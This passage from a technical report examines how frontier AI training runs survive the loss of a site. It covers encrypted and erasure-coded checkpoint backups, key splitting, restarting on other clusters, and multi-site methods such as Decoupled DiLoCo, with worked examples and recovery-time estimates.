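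Level 4 adds hardware that limits how much data can flow out of the protected site, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, that is 200 gigabytes a year. Level 5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes to leave per month. Copying out a single 28-terabyte checkpoint would take 140 years under the level 4 limit and 47 under the level 5 limit. RAND makes an exception at level 5 for weights sealed inside tamperproof hardware, but knew of no working example. Some of its experts thought limits on outgoing data were incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

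RAND allows several protected copies and leaves availability outside its scope, so its advice is aimed at copies that nobody tracks or guards, not at backups. But its approval procedure works only if full copies are rare. An operator who sends a checkpoint every hour cannot assemble several people and an executive 24 times a day. The workable alternative is to approve the backup channel once and guard it as strictly as the weights, though this is a weaker rule than RAND's.

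*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level, where the conflict between keeping copies at other sites and preventing theft is even sharper. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single facility. No network may connect two enclaves, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. If filling the disks, driving them to the other site and reading them takes 12 hours, a courier carrying 28 terabytes per trip averages 5.2 gigabits per second. But with one trip a day, the latest copy available for recovery is between 12 and 36 hours old.

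The draft lists availability as one of its three objectives, alongside confidentiality and integrity, but it has no controls for contingency planning, the family in the underlying US government catalog that deals with backups and alternate sites. Later versions may add them, since this draft covers only measures that need years of preparation. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a separate draft from the US standards agency, also looks for security gaps at AI data centers, and its recommendations are basic.

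### What a thief gains

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the thief's own machines, and the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards. IAPS points out that the terabyte size of frontier weights makes them harder to smuggle out than an idea or an algorithm, which a person can memorize.

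A link fast enough for useful backups is much more than fast enough to steal a model, because a thief need not copy all 28 terabytes. Models still work decently at 4 bits per weight, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only that much. For 2 trillion parameters this is 1 terabyte, which a 10-gigabit link carries in 13 minutes. RAND adds that in some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

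The full training state also lets a thief continue the run without the instability that comes from restarting with the weights alone. This is of little use to a criminal group with a few hundred chips, but a rival government with a large cluster could continue from the point the owner had reached without paying for the earlier work. It would probably value the code, settings and data records even more, because they reveal how the owner trains models in general. That is a reason to encrypt them under a different key from the weights.

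In the checkpoint layout that *LLMTailor* (2026) describes, the optimizer file contains the 32-bit master copy of the weights, so anyone who steals it has the model at higher precision than the weights file offers. Guarding the weights file closely therefore does not protect the model if the optimizer state, the bulkier part of the checkpoint, is stored with less care.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run are somewhat less attractive to thieves because the model is unfinished. They also predate most of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

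### Encrypting first, then spreading the copies

Encryption removes much of the conflict between keeping extra copies and preventing theft, because a copy that nobody at the storage site can read is nearly worthless to a thief there. The operator encrypts each checkpoint on campus with a fresh random key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the matching private key, which is kept elsewhere, can decrypt it. Systems on campus can therefore write backups but not read them, so an intruder there cannot read the archive. The live model in the chips' memory remains exposed.

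To restore a checkpoint, someone has to release the private key to the new cluster. NVIDIA describes an arrangement for serving models that would also suit restoring checkpoints. The model arrives fully encrypted, and the cluster can read the weights only after a key-release service checks evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software. This check could block recovery after a disaster, when the operator may have to take whatever cluster is free. If that cluster's chips or firmware are not on the approved list, the service will withhold the key. Approving several candidate clusters in advance avoids this.

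Encrypting the link as well involves a similar trade-off between security and availability. For connections between facilities outside the weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But the link fails if either device fails. If each works 99.9% of the time, expected downtime is about 18 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single device. The draft lists redundancy for these devices as an open question.

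Once the checkpoint is unreadable, the operator can put it in more places, and erasure coding does so without storing it whole in each. The method cuts the data into pieces and computes extra ones, so that some of the pieces suffice to rebuild the rest. In a 3-of-5 scheme, take three pieces of data with the values a = 4, b = 7 and c = 2, and compute two more:

$$p = a + b + c = 13, \qquad q = a + 2b + 3c = 24$$

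Five sites store one value each. If the sites with a and b burn down, the operator subtracts the known c and is left with a + b = 11 and a + 2b = 18, so b = 7 and a = 4. Any other pair of losses is recoverable too. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the extra pieces are no larger than the originals.)

For the 28-terabyte checkpoint, each of the five sites stores 9.3 terabytes, for a total of 47. Three complete copies would also survive the loss of any two sites, but they take 84 terabytes. Restoring from pieces needs three working sites and three working links at once, while restoring from a complete copy needs only one of each. Each piece also needs its own hash, because a single damaged piece would otherwise spoil the rebuilt file without showing which site it came from. Erasure coding doesn't encrypt the data. Three of the five sites each hold a third of it in readable form,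 more than the quarter that worried RAND, so the checkpoint has to be encrypted before it is split.

A storage site can also be built to receive data and never send any. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes one-way links, called data diodes, in its design for sites that serve models, and concludes that operators can build such sites with proven technology. In a typical fiber diode, one end has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software fault can reverse the flow. An intruder who gets into a backup vault over such a link therefore cannot take the checkpoint out by the same route.

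The diode also prevents the vault from acknowledging the files it receives, so the campus has no automatic way to learn that one arrived damaged. The operator therefore sends extra data for error correction, and staff at the vault check the hashes and report by another route. To restore from the vault, people must go there and carry disks out, which adds hours and depends on open roads. The diode does not protect the campus, where the backup link is still a high-bandwidth channel out. Encryption at the campus should run on separate hardware with no other way out, so that nobody can send readable weights over the link.

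### Holding the key without losing it

With all these arrangements, protecting 28 terabytes depends on protecting a key of perhaps 32 bytes. A key that small is easy to copy or steal, and the backup can't be read without it.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize operations on the weights, and suggest enforcing this by splitting knowledge of a secret between them. If the secret is a key, one holder can be given a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key, so that neither can learn anything about the key alone. This is safer than giving each holder half the digits, which would make the rest much easier to find by search. If either holder dies or loses their number, the key can't be recovered.

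Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, allows for missing holders. For a 3-of-5 scheme the operator hides the secret in a parabola. Let the secret be 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after division by 13. Choose two random coefficients, say 4 and 2:

$$f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x^2 \pmod{13}$$

The five holders receive f(1) = 11, f(2) = 8, f(3) = 9, f(4) = 1 and f(5) = 10. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can recover its value at zero, which is the secret. For the first three holders the formula is

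$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 33 - 24 + 9 = 18 \equiv 5 \pmod{13}$$

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because for each of its 13 possible values exactly one curve of this form passes through their two points. Real systems use a far larger prime. Each share is as large as the secret, so sharing the whole checkpoint this way would take 140 terabytes. Operators can instead split only the encryption key this way and use erasure coding for the encrypted checkpoint.

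To compare the arrangements, suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | Under 0.0001% | 23% |
| Two holders, both needed | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Five holders, all needed | 23% | Under 0.0001% |
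| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

RAND's highest security level allows no back door for lost keys, so if the key is gone, the data are gone forever. As long as the campus is standing, though, the operator loses only the archive of older versions, and can make a new key and have a fresh copy at the second site within hours. A new key does not undo a theft, because the thief may already have files encrypted with the old one. This favors strict rules for releasing the key, together with frequent checks that the holders still have working shares. A monthly check would catch most lost keys while the campus is still standing and the operator can make a new copy.

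The checks cannot catch a single event that causes the loss of both the campus and the keys. This can happen if a key server is in the same building as the checkpoints or, less obviously, if three of the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme work on the campus or travel to the same meeting. The percentages in the table assume independence, so they do not apply in such a case. With five shares and a threshold of three, the operator should place at most two in any one region. The loss of a region then leaves at least three shares elsewhere, and someone who seizes everything in one region holds at most two, which reveal nothing about the key.

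## Restarting an interrupted run on another cluster

If a good checkpoint and its keys survive elsewhere, an operator who has lost a campus can continue the run wherever enough suitable chips are available. The operator chooses a checkpoint, obtains chips, brings in the training data, divides the saved state among the new chips and rebuilds the software. Before continuing, the operator compares the first new training steps with the old run's records. No frontier laboratory appears to have published a test of this whole sequence. The evidence comes from smaller runs that changed clusters for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of good chips.

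### Choosing the checkpoint

The newest checkpoint may be unusable. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was unreadable because of an error in saving one of its pieces, so training resumed from step 2,909. A bad checkpoint can't be saved again after the campus is lost, so the operator should test the last few checkpoints while searching for chips.

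Restarting from a slightly earlier point than necessary lets the operator compare the training error, or loss, of the repeated steps with the old run's log, as in a restore drill. This works only if someone copied the log, which is tiny, off the campus along with the checkpoint.

### Where the chips come from

Ordinary online services can move to another region quickly. After the strikes in the Gulf, Careem restored its services in other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). A large training run is harder to move because it needs tens of thousands of chips at once, joined by a fast network.

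An idle standby cluster is the quickest source of replacement compute and the most expensive. A standby half the size of the main cluster adds 50% to chip costs for as long as it sits idle. For scale, SpaceX rents its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A cheaper standby does other work until the operator needs it, with the training software already installed and tested. *TrainMover* does something similar for single machines. It prepares replacements in the background, so only the latest training state has to be copied when they take over.

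That other work could be the company's own research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers. The research share includes training the main models, so some of that compute would be lost with the campus. Smaller jobs can give up their machines in an orderly way. In the Google system that *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes, a job that receives a shutdown notice finishes its outstanding work, saves a checkpoint and exits. Chips that serve users are harder to reassign, because customers would notice and the chips may be in many small groups without a fast network between them.

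Contracts with several cloud providers spread the risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main suppliers, alongside deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX capacity through 2029. Anthropic uses four families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs) and has built software that assigns work among them. If one supplier lost a campus, Anthropic would still have capacity from the others. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers with their own AI products could put their own needs first. They would be most tempted to do so after a disaster, when every customer of the lost campus is looking for chips.

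Little compute capacity is unsold. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to meet demand that took the company by surprise. Even small requests can fail. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study that ran a protein-structure model on rented machines, found no capacity in 9 of 50 attempts to get Nvidia's modest L4 GPU. It also lost several "spot" machines, which are cheap because the provider may take them back at any time. A synchronous run would stop whenever it lost one such machine. A recovery contract therefore has to let the operator displace other customers' work and protect the operator from being displaced.

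Chips at several sites may not work as one cluster. Constantin reports that SpaceX ran into delays on the links and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

Rebuilding is the slowest option. A new campus would restore the company's ability to train, but far too late for a run that had a month to go. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, using data from 2023 and 2024, estimates that lead times for transformers exceed two years and that delivery schedules have stretched from under a year to more than four. The largest sites still go up in under two years, presumably because their builders order such equipment well before construction. An operator who starts ordering after a loss has no such head start. Companies also reserve computing capacity far ahead. Roughly a quarter of Anthropic's commitments, by value, are for capacity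 that starts between 2028 and 2031.

### Bringing in the data

Training text is easy to move to another cluster. If a run uses 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), stored at four bytes each, and a third of them remain, the remaining 10 trillion take up 40 terabytes. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 9 hours. Training can resume before the copy finishes, since reading 10 trillion tokens over 60 days takes only about 62 megabits per second.

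*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model from the software company JetBrains with the data in France and the chips in the United States. A program on one machine fetched prepared pieces of the data into a queue in memory, and the chips read from that queue, so the delay across the Atlantic never held up training.

Larger collections take more planning. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report from Ant Group's Ling team, says that data and checkpoint backups for very large models can reach petabytes. Just listing 190 million files took the team's engineers more than six hours, which they cut to about ten minutes by listing the files in parallel.

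### Dividing the saved state among fewer chips

In a large run, each chip saves only the part of the model it holds, so the checkpoint's files follow the layout of the old cluster. Loading them onto a different number of chips requires resharding, which means dividing the saved state into new pieces.

If a 12-row matrix was split evenly across four chips, the checkpoint files hold rows 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. On three chips, each chip has to hold four rows, so the first needs all of the first file and row 4 from the second. The optimizer's two averages for those rows have to move with them, or the next update will use the wrong history.

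Converting directly between any two of ten layouts would require 90 converters. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs et al., 2024) uses a common format instead. For each parameter matrix, the software joins the fragments, removes any padding and writes three files, one with the 32-bit weights and two with the optimizer's running averages. The new cluster then splits these to fit its own layout. The conversion runs only when someone needs it, so it adds no overhead to ordinary saves. The developers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, used this method in training.

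ByteDance's *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids intermediate files by keeping one index that records where every saved piece belongs in its full matrix, so each new chip can read the parts it needs. It also saves the text that the data loader has read but not yet used, which would otherwise be lost in the move. ByteDance previously ran separate conversion jobs, which took 31 minutes on average when training resumed. Pre-training on its platform required 1,870 such reshardings in six months, so the operation is routine, and it takes little time compared with the weeks spent looking for chips.

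Fewer chips also means fewer groups holding a copy of the model. The operator can keep the training mathematics the same by giving each remaining group twice as much data per step. If K groups become K/2, each averages two gradients before the groups combine their results:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \;=\; \frac{1}{K/2}\sum_{j=1}^{K/2}\frac{g_{2j-1}+g_{2j}}{2}$$

On half the chips, each step takes about twice as long, but the number of steps and the schedule of update sizes stay the same. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no jump in the loss when a 6.7-billion-parameter model moved from two servers to four with its batch and update sizes unchanged. The closest published case to a restart on half the chips is Mellum 2. Kojic and colleagues moved it from 32 servers (256 GPUs) to 16 (128 GPUs) about halfway through training and found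 no material effect on quality. The move was planned, and the cluster was hundreds of times smaller than a frontier one.

### Rebuilding the software, perhaps for different chips

Rebuilding on the same kind of chip mostly means installing the recorded versions of the code, compilers and drivers and adjusting them to the new network. A different chip family needs different kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. *AXLearn* (2025) describes Apple's training system, which runs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. A shared compiler does much of the translation, but Apple's engineers had to give it hints and write some kernels by hand to get the best speed.

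Chips also differ in the number formats they support. A full checkpoint keeps the weights in 32 bits, so the new cluster can round them to whichever 16-bit format suits its chips. Some runs, including Mellum 2, save time by doing part of their arithmetic in 8 bits, which three of the five chip types that the Ling team used for its 290-billion-parameter model, Ling-Plus, do not support. The fastest of the five has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the most readily available has a peak of 370 trillion. Replacing 50,000 of the fastest chips would therefore take about 134,000 of the most readily available ones.

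Even in the same format, results differ slightly because chips add numbers in different orders. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. These differences are usually harmless, but they make real mistakes harder to spot.

Mistakes are common when moving software between chip families. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes an AI agent moving ten small research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. Eight of the ten moves met the project's goal, but 53 of 70 attempts to run the programs failed, 26 of them without any error message. In one case, accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89% because a library limited the size of each chip's gradient before averaging instead of after. With a limit of 1 and gradients of 3 and −1, averaging first gives 1, while limiting first gives 0. The fault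 appeared on four chips but not on one. A laboratory that already trains on both GPUs and TPUs has presumably found many such faults, although that does not prove it can switch mid-run.

Ling-Plus had the same problem at a larger scale. Its developers checked the basic operations on each platform before moving, but the loss still diverged. They had to match whole modules across platforms, first in the forward pass and then when calculating gradients, and correct errors in how the chips communicated. After that, results on two of the chip types were almost identical, at 82.3% and 82.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

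### Comparing the new run with the old one

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a method for finding such faults, which China Telecom used before training models of up to a trillion parameters on Huawei chips. Engineers run a tiny model on one chip of each kind with the same weights and data. If the first losses differ, the fault is in the forward pass; if the losses differ only after the first update, it is in the gradients or the optimizer. The engineers then add chips and enlarge the model until a discrepancy appears, and compare intermediate values to find its source. In one project the first losses matched but the gradients did not, and the cause was a difference in weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

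This method needs both kinds of chip, and after a disaster the old cluster is gone. The operator should therefore do the comparison in advance, or keep a few machines of the old type at another site.

How close the curves should be depends on the move. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that when the Ling team trained a later model on two kinds of GPU, the loss difference fluctuated around zero and averaged less than 0.1%. A gap that keeps growing is a warning sign, but some shifts are harmless. After Mellum 2's move, the measure of how evenly it used its sub-networks improved abruptly, but only because the software averaged the measure over more pieces of data in each step.

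A resumed run with a matching curve may still produce a different model. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) resumed a 25-million-parameter model on new layouts. Switching layouts 10% of the way through training substantially changed the final model's predictions, while switching at 84% barely changed them. Across the experiments, the layout made no difference to quality. An operator who switches on day 60 of a 90-day run, 67% of the way through, should therefore expect an equally good model that may differ in detail from the one the old campus would have produced.

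### A 90-day run that loses its site on day 60

Suppose the run used 100,000 chips and the operator finds 50,000 of the same kind. The recovery time depends mostly on preparation. The durations below are assumptions, and the steps run one after another.

| Step | Prepared cluster | Unprepared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and check the checkpoint | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Obtain and test the chips | 1 day | 12 days |
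| Bring in the data | Already there | 1.5 days |
| Reshard and load | 6 hours | 1 day |
| Rebuild the software | 12 hours | 4 days |
| Compare with the old run | 1 day | 2 days |
| **Recovery time** | **3 days** | **21 days** |

The remaining work is 30 days on 100,000 chips, or 3 million chip-days, which takes 60 days on 50,000. With R as the recovery time, ℓ as the work lost since the checkpoint (both in days) and S as the number of chips, the run finishes late by

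$$D = R + (30+\ell)\cdot\frac{100{,}000}{S} - 30$$

Each lost hour of the run takes two hours to repeat on a cluster with half as many chips. Restarting from an hour-old copy therefore adds two hours, and restarting from a 36-hour-old copy delivered by courier adds three days. The next table doesn't include this extra time.

| Chips available | Training time left | Finish, prepared cluster | Finish, unprepared cluster |
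|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 days | Day 93 | Day 111 |
| 75,000 | 40 days | Day 103 | Day 121 |
| 50,000 | 60 days | Day 123 | Day 141 |
| 25,000 | 120 days | Day 183 | Day 201 |
| 10,000 | 300 days | Day 363 | Day 381 |

Preparation saves 18 days whatever the size of the cluster. Extra chips save more time when the cluster is small. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 chips saves 60 days, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 saves only 30 more.

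The 60 days could be somewhat shorter, because a smaller cluster fails less often. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for a Meta job on 32,000 GPUs (not the Llama 3 run, which used about 16,000), a 100,000-chip cluster would spend about 80% of its time training and a 50,000-chip cluster about 90%, with the rest lost to ordinary restarts. That difference would shorten the 60 days to about 53. But if hastily adapted software reaches only 80% of the old speed per chip, the 60 days become 75.

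The operator can also restart before a full-sized cluster is available. If 50,000 prepared chips start on day 63 and another 50,000 join on day 93, half of the remaining work is done by day 93 and the run finishes on day 108, plus a short stop to reshard again. If the operator instead waited until day 93 to start on all 100,000, the run would finish on day 123, the same day as with 50,000 throughout.

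## Training one model across several sites

In the 90-day example, a well-prepared operator still needed three days to restart, and then had to use whatever chips were free. An operator who spreads the run over several sites from the start may avoid the restart. If each site holds a full copy of the model and one site is lost, the others can keep training on chips that already run the right software. This requires links between sites that are fast enough to keep the copies in agreement, and software that can continue without the missing site. Several companies have trained models over long links, but there is much less evidence that a run can survive the permanent loss of a site.

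### What can cross a long link

A large run divides its work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, chips split individual matrices among themselves and exchange partial results many times per step. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips. In pipeline parallelism, groups of chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results along. In data parallelism, described earlier, groups of chips average their gradients once per step.

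*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes Meta's training jobs on 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Tensor and expert parallelism stay within one zone of a building, pipeline stages can be in different zones, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings, so only 11.3% of the traffic leaves a building. The links between buildings can carry only an eighth to a third of what the chips could send at full speed, but this adds little time because most of the exchange overlaps with computation. The chips compute the gradients of the last layers first and send them while computing the rest.

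Distance slows training more when the network loses packets. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a training step took 7% longer when the delay on each link rose from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, roughly the delay of 200 km of fiber. When the network also lost 0.02% of its packets, the same increase in delay lengthened the step by 30%, because resending a packet takes at least another trip over the link. With pipeline stages in different buildings, the step lengthened by 10% without packet loss and 93% with it. Packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building.

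The fastest layout can leave a run more vulnerable to losing a site. Mixture-of-experts models have very large gradients because every expert needs its own, but adding experts does not enlarge their intermediate results. On a test network where the links between two clusters ran at a sixteenth of full speed, a model with 128 experts trained 49% faster with its layers divided between the clusters than with data parallelism between them. However, each cluster then holds only some of the layers, so losing either cluster stops the run.

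Meta's standard data-parallel layout divides the model's weights among chips in all the buildings, so no single building holds a full copy. Li and colleagues also tested a layout that, like FT-HSDP, keeps a complete copy in each group of chips. It needs more memory and was slightly slower on moderately fast links, but 7% faster on the slowest ones.

NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs split equally between two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. Throughput was over 96% of what the same number of GPUs achieved at one site. A 4% loss of throughput would add almost four days to a 90-day run, even if nothing goes wrong.

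The long link between sites carries little because the sites add up their gradients in three stages. Suppose each site has two chips, with gradients (1, 2) and (3, 4) at one site and (5, 6) and (7, 8) at the other. Within each site, one chip adds the first numbers and the other adds the second, which gives 4 and 6 at one site and 12 and 14 at the other. Each chip then exchanges its sum with its counterpart at the other site and adds the two, so both sites have 16 and 20. Finally, the chips at each site share these results, and all four hold (16, 20). Each site sends the equivalent of one gradient over the long link, however many chips it has.

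Each site in NVIDIA's test also kept a full set of optimizer state, so a surviving site would have everything it needed to continue. Ordinary synchronous software would still stop when a site was lost, and the run would have to restart at half its former size. NVIDIA has published results on speed but not on the loss of a site.

### A synchronous run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far larger, hypothetical design. It spreads a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The design is meant to use spare power in many places rather than to survive attacks.

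The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days, with a step every 4.8 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient is 144 terabytes. Links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of one modern transatlantic cable, would carry the gradient in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's trip around the ring would add 24 milliseconds. Even if none of the exchange overlaps with computation, it adds less than 5% to each step and at most five days to the training run.

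Burying the fiber would cost about $290 million, and the switches would cost about $120 million. Together that is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. Each link between sites adds a point of failure, checkpointing and scheduling become more complicated, and a network across many states needs many permits.

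If each site and its links work 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent, all 23 sites work at once only 97.7% of the time. A run that needs every site would lose more than two days in 100. If the software could keep training without a failed site, the same design would be very robust, since losing even the largest site would remove only about 8% of the computing power.

### Exchanging less often

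DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites by letting them drift apart for a while. It divides the chips into learners, each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own data. All learners start from the same weights, Θ_old. Each takes H ordinary training steps by itself and arrives at slightly different weights, θ_m for learner m. The difference between the old weights and the new ones is that learner's outer gradient. With M learners, the system averages the outer gradients and updates the shared model:

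$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\Theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \Theta_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\left(\Theta_{\text{old}}, \Delta\right)$$

OuterOpt is a second optimizer that works on these large, infrequent updates. If a parameter starts at 10 and two learners move it to 8 and 9, their outer gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts that average from 10 and gets 8.5, the average of the learners' values. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and greatly improves the model.

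With 500 local steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this reduces quality only slightly, but the loss grows with the number of learners. Going from one learner to eight reduces quality about as much as training with 1.5 times less compute.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the links never have to carry the whole model at once. For a model with 2 trillion parameters and steps of 20 seconds (the average in Meta's large jobs), sending the full 16-bit gradient at every step requires a steady 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, while sending one of 24 fragments per step requires 67 gigabits per second.

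Both versions still make the learners wait for one another at each exchange, so one dead site can halt them all.

### Training without waiting

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, remove the waiting. The learners no longer exchange updates directly. They communicate with a central synchronizer, or syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the model. In their main experiments, the model has 24 fragments and one is due at each step:

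1. Each learner trains on its own data and reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has completed.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. The usual quorum is one.
3. The syncer waits a little longer, for at most about one training step, so that slower learners can contribute. This is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their outer gradients and updates the shared version.
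5. It sends the updated fragment to all learners, which put it in place of their own version. They keep training throughout.

The syncer gives more weight to learners that have done more work. For each fragment, a learner's weight is

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

where both counts start from the last time the learner received that fragment. Suppose two learners have each taken 24 steps, but one has lost a third of its chips and processed 16 million tokens instead of 24 million. Its weight is 10.7 against 24, so it has 31% of the influence, although it processed 40% of the tokens.

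In a test on two generations of Google's chips, waiting for all eight learners kept the cluster busy only 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often used one learner's work at a time. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept the cluster fully busy.

### Simulated chips and real ones

The main evidence for resilience is a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows goodput for different numbers of learners. "Elastic" data-parallel training can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but training pauses while the software rearranges the work.

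| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips reach the same 88% as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because each learner is a cluster of 150,000 and a failure interrupts only the learner where it occurs. At 100,000 chips, the failure rate used here would mean a failure about every 5 minutes, much more often than Meta's estimate of one every 18 minutes.

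The researchers simulated the million-chip clusters by generating a timeline of chip failures. They then applied that timeline to training on about a thousand real chips, reducing the amount of data per step in proportion to the simulated losses. The goodput figures come from the timeline, and the model quality results come from real training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners through the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures.

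These results look better than the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI reports for the original DiLoCo. With a 2-billion-parameter model, ten times more data raised the text score of ordinary training by 6.7 points, so 1.5 times more should raise it by a little over one point. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.7 points below ordinary training on the smallest dataset and 0.4 above it on the largest. Its penalty therefore seems small, at least for the sizes tested. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

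Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard and colleagues report that the eight learners trained about as fast as they would have in one data center. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was at least ten times slower, although the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because a large project would reserve much more bandwidth.

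### When a site does not come back

The simulated chips fail independently and return after a delay. An attack can remove a whole site for good.

If M equal sites each hold a full copy of the model and one site is lost, (M − 1)/M of the computing power remains. The table applies this to the 90-day run on 100,000 chips, assuming the site is lost on day 60 and not replaced.

| Equal sites | Power left after losing one | Finish | Power left after losing two | Finish |
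|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Day 120 | None | Needs a restart elsewhere |
| 4 | 75% | Day 100 | 50% | Day 120 |
| 8 | 87.5% | Day 94 | 75% | Day 100 |

A restart on 50,000 prepared chips finished on day 123, so continuing without a restart saves only three days with the same number of chips. The larger benefit is that the operator does not need to find 50,000 other chips after a disaster.

More sites also mean more chances of losing one. If each site has an independent 2% chance of destruction during the run, a run on a single campus has a 2% chance of losing all its computing power. With eight sites, the chance of losing at least one is 15%, but the chance of losing all of them is negligible. The average share of computing power lost is 2% in both cases. Spreading the run makes some loss more likely, but that loss causes a modest delay rather than a catastrophe.

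The finish dates assume that the surviving learners process all the remaining data. In the published design, each learner reads its own share, and training ends after a fixed number of shared steps, regardless of how many learners contributed. An operator who loses a site therefore has to reassign its unread data and extend the schedule. At 20 seconds per step, the syncer collects every fragment about once every eight minutes, so losing a site erases at most several minutes of one learner's finished work.

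Some evidence suggests that the model would tolerate the change. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and up to twelve temporary ones, which joined and left on a schedule that simulated using spare chips at night. The final scores were about the same as with four learners throughout. One reason may be how the syncer combines the outer gradients. These point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged, and with plain averaging, dropping from eight learners to four would make the updates about 41% larger. The syncer avoids this for most of the model by averaging lengths and directions separately. However, the temporary learners left on schedule, which is less disruptive than losing them in an explosion.

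The syncer is a more serious weakness. Douillard and colleagues run it on ordinary processors because these rarely fail, but that reliability doesn't protect them from a fire. The software has one part for each learner, and the design assumes that this part keeps working when its learner fails. If the operator puts both at the same site, a fire there could destroy both. If the whole syncer were lost, the learners would not stop at once, because they never wait for it, but their models would drift further apart with every step.

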